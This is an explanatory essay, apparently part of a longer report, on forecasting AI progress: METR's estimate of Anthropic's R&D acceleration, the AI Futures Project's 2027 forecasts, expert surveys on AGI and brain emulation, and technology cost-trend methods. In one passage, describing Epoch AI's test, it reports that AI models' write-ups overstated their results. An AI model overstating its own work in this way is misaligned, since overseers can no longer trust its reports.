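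The doubling time rests on self-reports too. In seven months, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because Anthropic's Mythos model had been well above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If the staff exaggerate by the same proportion each time, the doubling time is still right, but if growing enthusiasm makes them exaggerate more, the estimate will be too short.

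Other respondents' answers imply slower growth. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The first two estimates imply that the gain (the multiplier minus one) doubles in about seven months, and the last two imply about twenty. Value of work and programming speed are different measures, but value is arguably closer to what drives research.

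Faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also have to think, read results and wait for experiments. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa worked out what the eightfold rise in code output reported by Anthropic could mean. If researchers used to spend half their time programming, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant programming would only double code output. The eightfold rise rules out such a strict bottleneck, unless much of the new code is worthless. But it is compatible both with programming that is at least 23 times faster while other work holds research back, and with a smaller speed-up in which the extra code is more valuable. This is Kwa's own opinion, and some of his METR colleagues disagree.

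### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

A more direct approach is to measure whether AI is improving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

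The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the scores of the public models alone, but that the scores of unreleased internal models don't fit that explanation.

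The acceleration has therefore been measured, though only in benchmark scores and at one company. What caused it is a matter of judgement. METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve it through faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is a plausible reason but also one that suits Anthropic.

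Anthropic's statements changed during the autumn. In August the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report called it plausible that the company had passed that level, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on what it expects of future models, not on what it has observed in current ones.

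Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must supply all the extra growth in effective compute, so it must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that a is 0.5, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate of the labour increase needed today to about 10 times.

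Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which seems to support Cotra's estimate. But in August Kokotajlo estimated the uplift for programming alone at 2, and the uplift for programming should be higher than the uplift for research as a whole. For both Kokotajlo's and Cotra's estimates to be right, uplift minus one would have had to grow ninefold in three months. Either Kokotajlo's estimate was much too low or Cotra's is too high.

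Tadepalli gives a reason to suspect the second. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR's point about training compute doesn't cover this experimental computing. If software were improving 2.5 times as fast as before, Greenblatt's exponents imply that labour alone would have to increase 5.3-fold to explain it. If computing power for experiments had also doubled relative to its old trend, a threefold increase in labour would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in experimental computing is counted.

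### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its dates within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Crediting AI with 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same figure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

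All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

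| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July to September 2027 | Measured pace, with assumed values for taste |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The company's own figures |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Measured scores, combined with self-reports or an assumed starting point |
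| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
| Run the full model and keep only the cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate, with its redacted evidence |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not five independent pieces of evidence. Most depend on data from Anthropic, and the earliest depends heavily on the 80% guess. Combining METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 with the 80% guess gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. Keeping the figure of 1.9 but accepting Tadepalli's argument gives a speed-up below 1.45. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the lower estimate would have been little surprise.

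The method that produced the February 2027 date also has a problem. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance, the few simulations that match the event have extreme settings, which lead to a very early explosion. Keeping only these simulations is the right correction if the model's settings were wrong, but if its structure was wrong, they may be no better a guide than the discarded ones. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no strong conclusion. They deserve credit for publishing the 4% figure, since few forecasters show readers how badly an event surprised them.

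### Compute, data and experiments

Whether the acceleration can feed on itself depends on what happens when labour becomes plentiful and something else stays scarce. In Greenblatt's formula, more labour always helps. An alternative is to treat labour and experiments as complements, so that each is of little use without the other:

pace of software progress = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

Here L and C are measured relative to their old trends, so both used to be 1. The table compares the two formulas when C stays at 1.

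| Labour uplift | Pace with Greenblatt's formula | Pace if labour and experiments are complements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 45 times | 2.0 times |

With an uplift of 2, it would be hard to tell from the data which formula was right. With an uplift of 1,000, the first formula gives an explosion, while the second only doubles the pace. If Anthropic's software is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast through labour alone, the second formula must be wrong, because the pace cannot exceed 2 when C is 1. But if Anthropic also doubled its computing power for experiments, the limit rises to 4 and the second formula is consistent with that speed-up. Tadepalli's objection therefore matters for predicting the future as well as for explaining the past year.

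Forecasters who expect an explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, so skill can partly replace chips. Research taste therefore has a large role in the AI Futures Project's model. The evidence on AI's taste is mixed. In preliminary results that the group cited in August, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments whose value could be checked, but METR's staff found no use for the tests that AI designed.

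Data could be another limit. The group's model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make the dates a little later. Training time could be a third limit, because a better training method doesn't help AI researchers until somebody has trained a new model with it. Adding this delay to the August model made a very fast explosion less likely. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details behind that finding are redacted.

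*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, directly tested whether AI can invent a better way to train AI. Epoch AI asked models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

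This is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can make researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments even if it seldom has the important idea. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But the condition a > b assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people must supply an essential part of it, labour does not grow in proportion to the quality of the software, so AI alone cannot sustain the explosion.

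The test covered one method, and Anthropic's researchers use stronger models than the two that failed. AI has also produced major new ideas in mathematics, where checking a proof takes little compute, but testing a training method requires training a model with it, which takes chips and time. A model that matched the human method without having seen it, on a similar budget for experiments, would be much better evidence for a date in 2027 than another rise in reported uplift.

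## What do surveys of experts measure?

Almost every model of brain emulation or superhuman AI contains a number that its maker had to guess. Survey researchers instead ask many experts directly for the date they expect the technology to arrive. The result depends on who replies, how the question is worded and how the replies are combined. Changing the wording alone can shift the estimated date by decades.

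Three recent surveys cover different events. *What are memories made of?* reports when neuroscientists expect emulation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports when AI researchers expect machines to be able to do everything better than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates for AGI from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters.

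| | Neuroscientists, 2024 | AI researchers, 2023 | Forecasting panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A digital copy of a brain whose behaviour nobody can tell from the original's | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | A majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists |
| Form of the answer | Years from a list that includes "never" | Years or probabilities, assigned at random | The chance that it happens before 2100, then the year if it does |
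| 50% date | 2125 for a human brain | 2047 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

### What neuroscientists expect of emulation

Between August and October 2024, the neuroscience team emailed people who had published on the physical traces that memories leave in the brain and people who had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience. About 4,100 invitations arrived, 312 people responded, and 230 of them answered every required question. A response rate below 8% could bias the results, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply.

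Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species. The medians were:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are much later than those given by people who work on emulation. Schons expects a convincing fly emulation within three to eight years, whereas the neuroscientists put the chance of emulating even the much simpler worm by 2045 at only 50%. The survey's demanding definition may explain part of the difference. The neuroscientists' date for human emulation is also about sixty years later than the conditional median of 2064 in Sandberg's model.

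The human date is less precise than it looks. Respondents had to choose the nearest year from a list that went up in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200. Anyone thinking of a year between 2110 and 2137 would have picked 2125. Some people may also have chosen 2125 simply to mean a very long time, since it was the option closest to a hundred years away.

The team also asked about brains preserved by chemical fixation and deep cooling, a process that keeps the brain's structure but stops its activity. Respondents estimated the probability that such a brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40% if the only recordings of brain activity came from other members of the species, and 62% if scientists had also recorded the animal's own brain cells before preservation.

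An easier task, decoding at least some memories from a preserved brain, got almost the same median estimate, 41%. Answers to this question clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave an estimate near the median. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them, as their own estimates correlated at 0.76 with their guesses about what the others would say.

The median 62% chance that an animal could be emulated from a complete map of its brain and recordings of its cells is hard to reconcile with the median date of 2200 for a 90% chance of human emulation. The two medians may come from different respondents, and some respondents may have had another method of emulation in mind. But the mismatch suggests that many of them didn't check their dates against their other answers.

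The respondents' answers about how brains store memories are probably better evidence than the dates they gave, because they study memory. About 70% agreed that memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. But most also thought that reading a memory from a static brain would require measuring the types and positions of at least some individual molecules. If they are right, a wiring map alone won't be enough to emulate a brain with its memories, and scanning will be harder than one would expect from the number of neurons and synapses.

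### Two questions that should have had the same answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team tried to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions by paying respondents, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and sending many reminders. About 15% of those contacted took part, twice the rate in the neuroscience survey, and 95% of those who started reached the end.

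The team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks or earlier, but the forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later.

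The form of the answer mattered as well. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the chance of the event within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the original answers, whose medians were:

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Combined 50% date |
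|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 | 30% | 2047 |
| All occupations | 70 | 2% | 2116 |

People who think an event has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years should say 50% when asked for its chance within 20 years. But the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found the same twofold gap. The 50% date was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. They don't know which kind of answer is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

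They can't fully explain the gap between tasks and occupations either. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The question about occupations also came after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over.

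That last step may have led respondents to think more carefully about the later date than the earlier one, since anyone estimating when every job will be automated should consider the jobs that are hardest to automate. But the step helps only if respondents can tell which jobs those are. The category they named most often was computer and mathematical work, where AI has since advanced very quickly.

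Forecasts for single tasks are also inconsistent with the overall date, which should not be earlier than the date for any one task. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. That is three years after the forecast date for machines doing every task better than people. Different respondents answered the two questions, so a small gap could be due to chance.

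The overall date also moves more abruptly than the dates for its parts. The 50% date for all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then fell to 2047 in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys and may have changed researchers' general impression of AI much more than their views on what it would learn to do next.

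The title of a later AI Impacts survey, from 2024, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the expected dates have moved earlier again. But those researchers answered before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed. The expected dates have shifted by 13 years in one year before, so they may have shifted a good deal since the survey.

People who reply could also differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, which would make the dates too early. AI Impacts measured only one relevant bias, and it made the date slightly too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to take part, and they expected machines to outdo people at every task 11 years earlier than the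 others did. Neither bias is likely to affect the date as much as asking about occupations instead of tasks.

### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent supplied only three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace and colleagues turned the points into a complete curve by fitting a gamma distribution, in which the probability of the event happening at time t is proportional to:

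t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

The values of k and θ set the curve's shape and how far it stretches into the future. With only two adjustable values, the curve can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that when the fit was poor, the curve often matched two of the points and ignored the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This misrepresents the respondent, but the overall result hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points.

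The next step is to combine the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the event happens by year t, and there are N respondents, Grace and colleagues calculate:

combined probability by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The published date is the year when this average reaches 50%. Averaging the years people gave would produce absurd results, because a few people write enormous numbers. The median answer for the time until a 50% chance of automating all tasks was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310. For automating all occupations, the mean was about 784,000 years.

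An older survey had the same problem on a smaller scale. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". For the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, though a mean can't include answers of "never".

Adamczewski prefers the median of the probabilities to their mean, though he is far from sure that it is better. Suppose five people put the chance of an event by 2040 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 90%, and its chance by 2100 at 5%, 60%, 95%, 100% and 100%.

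| | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21% | 72% |
| Median | 5% | 95% |

The confident person at the end of the first list raises the mean for 2040, and the doubter at the start of the second lowers the mean for 2100. The median is not affected by how extreme their answers are, so it gives a lower probability for 2040 and a higher one for 2100 than the mean does. Adamczewski found this pattern in every question he examined.

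A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small probabilities more weight. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the result is about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the result drops to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean drops only from 5.5% to 5.05%. The extra weight is reasonable if people who say 0.1% have good grounds for it. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the survey because many of the fitted curves give probabilities indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the combined result zero.

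He also merged the answers on tasks and occupations, since he sees no good reason to publicise only one. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. News reports had mostly used the figure for tasks, 2047, which was the earlier of two dates from the same survey. Merging the answers is fairer than choosing the convenient one, but they contradict each other, and perhaps nobody in the survey believed the compromise date of 2073.

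A single year can't show how much the researchers disagree. In the merged results, a quarter of them gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Opinion on the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100 was split between people who thought it almost impossible and people who thought it almost certain. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date for all tasks, only 10% said "a lot".

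### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows running the system to cost up to five times as much as paying a person to do the work. Leaving out physical work and allowing the extra cost make this definition easier to meet than the AI researchers' "every task", while the 90th-percentile standard makes it harder.

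The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 60% by 2065.

| Year | Chance by then if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

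The panel's answers therefore imply that AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. Linear interpolation between the values for 2050 and 2065 puts the overall chance at 50% in 2057 or 2058. This result is approximate because the calculation treats medians from separate questions as one person's answers. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047, which implies a 40% chance by then.

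The panel is far more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, the project gave at least a 35% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's answers imply only a 20% chance of an easier milestone by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier, before METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, but its members would have to change their minds a great deal to close the gap.

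No test could establish the day AGI arrives, so the institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Forecasters use such questions because a vote gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts later.

A similar question led to a dispute in 2025. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what percentage of panellists would then choose each as the best match. It announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a commenter objected that this misreported the answers, because the experts had predicted vote shares, not the probability of each scenario.

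Suppose one panellist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and everyone else "slow". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that dramatic progress will lead everyone to choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both expect an average vote of 23% for "rapid", but the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote, while the second gives it a 23% chance. If the second panellist reports the most likely share instead of the average, the answer is 0%. The published 23% could therefore have come from people with very different beliefs about AI. The objection was correct, and the institute changed its wording to say that experts expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

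The choice of scenarios may also have influenced the answers. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Panellists who expected less progress had to choose the closest match, and the label "slow" may have made them think their own expectations were unusually low.

The AGI question of 2026 avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities, because panellists directly estimate the chance of a majority. But they are still forecasting opinion, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045. Panellists might also raise their standards as they get used to more capable machines. These effects could add some years to the date, though probably few compared with the 26 years between the panel's 25% and 75% dates.

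### When an expert's judgement is reliable

People become good at forecasting when they can learn from their mistakes. Weather forecasters predict rain every day and find out the next day whether they were right. After hundreds of forecasts, they can tell whether it rains on about 70% of the days when they gave a 70% chance of rain. They need both quick feedback and repetition, because one wet day is little evidence of whether 70% was the right number. It also helps if experts can split a problem into parts and judge each one separately. Errors are then easier to find, and the experts may have experience with some of the parts even if the whole problem is new.

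Experts can't practise predicting when AGI or human emulation will first arrive, because each first arrival happens only once. They also get no feedback on their forecasts in the meantime, and most of the neuroscientists surveyed will be dead by 2125. Grace and colleagues recognise this when they call their respondents "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't teach anyone how to judge whether an event has a 10% chance of happening in 2027.

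Superforecasters have the forecasting practice that researchers lack, but mostly on geopolitical questions that could be settled fairly soon. It is uncertain whether their skill carries over to AI. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more.

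Some questions in these surveys come with feedback. The institute asked its panel for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. A panellist who gets such corrections several times a year can learn to expect faster progress. But to predict from these task lengths when AGI will arrive, they would also need to know how the two are related, and the corrections don't show that.

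The problems can be split into parts, but the surveys do little of this. Grace and colleagues asked for dates for 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high-quality machine learning paper, and got about 250 estimates for each. Researchers who build the relevant systems may well judge some of these tasks better than "every task". But each person saw only four tasks, and nobody had to show how their dates for those tasks led to an overall date.

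### Dates without reasons

The three surveys differ in how far they asked respondents to explain their forecasts. The AI researchers answered a question about causes, estimating how much AI progress would have slowed over the past decade if only half as much of one input had been available. They thought that slower falls in the cost of computing would have had the largest effect, and reductions in researcher effort or algorithmic progress the smallest, though opinions varied widely. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered 0% or 100%.

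Answers like these concern the same inputs that Cotra used to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, but the question was about the past decade, not about how the inputs would grow. A researcher could say that computing matters most and then give a date that isn't based on the price of chips. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and says people should treat them as rough estimates. It defends publishing them by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about AI, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

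The Forecasting Research Institute also collected written rationales from its panel and asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Readers can therefore see whether two people who both predict AGI in 2050 do so for the same reason, or whether one expects a shortage of computing power to delay it and the other thinks an idea is missing.

The neuroscientists wrote hundreds of optional comments, which the team has not yet analysed. Some who agreed that memories lie mainly in synaptic connections added that the answer could "go either way" or was "wild speculation". Others were unsure what counts as an emulation. The survey asked in detail about how brains store memories, but it asked only for the final date of emulation, not about the steps leading to it. These respondents were well placed to estimate one of those steps, the neuroscience delay that Sandberg had to guess.

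## How well does technology forecasting work over decades?

Nobody can yet score the experts' predicted dates for AGI or human brain emulation, because neither exists. Forecasts of other technologies are easier to check, because researchers have decades of cost records for many products and the dates given in many old predictions have passed. Both kinds of evidence show how fast forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead, but the cost records cover only technologies that people could already build.

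### Cost trends in dozens of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. They pretended to stand at a date in the past, fitted each formula to the data up to then and compared its predictions with what happened next. The two most important formulas were:

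- Moore's law: cost = a × e^(−μt)
- Wright's law: cost = a × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the number of units ever made, and a, μ and w are constants fitted to each technology. Under Moore's law in this general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles.

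Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because cumulative production x usually grows exponentially, and when it grows at a constant rate g, the laws give the same curve, with w = μ/g. A formula that combined them fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. It also found that the two laws usually err in the same direction, so getting the same date from both adds little evidence beyond getting it from one.

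Forecast accuracy depended far more on the technology than on the formula. Some products, such as beer and aluminium, were much easier to forecast than others. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

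### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a formula for the size of such errors. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

A shock is permanent in this model. If a shortage of materials raises the price of solar panels this year, the model starts next year's forecast from the higher price and doesn't expect a return to the old trend line. Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks t years ahead. If K is the typical size of a shock, the average squared error is:

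K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which partly cancel out. The second comes from estimating the drift wrongly, an error that repeats every year and never cancels. With 20 years of past changes, the formula gives:

| | 10 years ahead | 50 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| From new shocks (t) | 10 | 50 |
| From the wrong drift (t²/m) | 5 | 125 |
| Sum | 15 | 175 |
| Typical error, in units of K | 3.9 | 13.2 |
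| Solar panels: error in price | 1.8 times | 7.3 times |
| Solar panels: error in date | 6 years | 20 years |
| Transistors: error in price | 2.5 times | 24 times |
| Transistors: error in date | 2 years | 6 years |

The typical forecast error at 50 years is 3.4 times the error at 10 years. Once the horizon is longer than the record of past data, the main source of error changes from new shocks to a wrong estimate of the drift (the average rate of change). Cotra's forecast of transformative AI made a similar error by assuming too low a rate of algorithmic progress.

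The last four rows use Farmer and Lafond's measurements. Solar panels got about 10% cheaper each year, with K at 0.15. For transistors, the drift was five times as large and K was 0.24. Transistor prices are therefore harder to predict, but it is easier to predict when they will reach a given level, because they fall so fast that a large error in price shifts the date only slightly.

In tests on past data, errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this makes the typical errors in the table about a third larger. There were also some signs that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

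There is much less evidence about 50-year forecasts than about 10-year ones. Farmer and Lafond's main tests stop at 20 years. They also checked horizons of up to 73 years, but only one of their series, the price of milk in the United States, is long enough to test anything beyond 34 years. The figures for 50 years thus come from extrapolating the formula itself.

The choice of technologies also makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They needed the whole record to make that choice, and someone forecasting the price of nuclear power in its early years couldn't have known that it would be dropped. Experts did no better, since for several decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

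### What keeps a trend going

A trend can also change course. *From Sputnik to Starship* applies Wright's law to the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit, for which the experience curve became steeper around 2010. It forecasts that the cost will fall from about $3,800 now to $300 in 2040, assuming that the mass launched keeps growing at 13.3% a year, its average rate since the curve became steeper. Wright's law gives a cost for each level of production, so predicting when a cost will be reached requires a forecast of production.

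Armstrong and Sotala test a model by imagining a slightly different history, in which anything the model leaves out can change. They call this a counterfactual resiliency check. Suppose that demand for computer chips had collapsed in 1990. Moore's law leaves out demand, so anyone who relies on it has to believe that chips would have kept improving on schedule. Wright's law implies that improvement would have slowed. The two laws fit the historical data almost equally well, but the check shows that they make different assumptions about what drives progress.

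Some historians might hold that the Industrial Revolution depended on Protestantism, which was a fluke. They can't also accept Robin Hanson's model, in which the timing of such revolutions is predictable. Checking whether the two views are compatible shows what the two sides would have to settle before they could agree on a forecast.

Brain-recording technology does worse than computing on this check, because a few funders with other priorities could have changed its growth rate considerably. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate fivefold growth per decade for brain data. Even if that estimate is accurate, it may be a poor guide to the next fifty years.

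### Base rates for an event that has never happened

There are no past prices to plot for AGI, which Davidson (2021) defined as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, he asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in and that they had not yet succeeded.

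He started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the outset, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(n + 2). The field began in 1956, so there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

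The trouble is that Laplace's rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year and 91% within ten. No sensible person would have believed that in 1956. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N, and used this formula:

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

The number v reflects how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. A large v means that failures change it slowly. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and with v = 1 the chance of success within the next k years simplifies to:

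k / (N − 1 + n + k)

His central choice for N was 300. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. From 2020 to 2100 there are 80 more trials, so the chance of AGI by 2100 is 80 / (299 + 64 + 80), or 18%. The chance by 2036 is 4%.

To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with other things that people have tried to achieve. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years. A list of successes is biased towards things that turned out to be possible, so he derived an optimistic value of 1/50 from this class and a more conservative one of 1/300. He thought anything below 1/3,000 hard to defend. Famous mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, because that was roughly the share of open ones that mathematicians settled each year. The starting year is open to argument too. These are the resulting chances of AGI by 2100, seen from 2020:

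| First year of trying | 1/50 | 1/170 | 1/300 | 1/3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power like the brain's became affordable | 54% | 30% | 20% | 3% |
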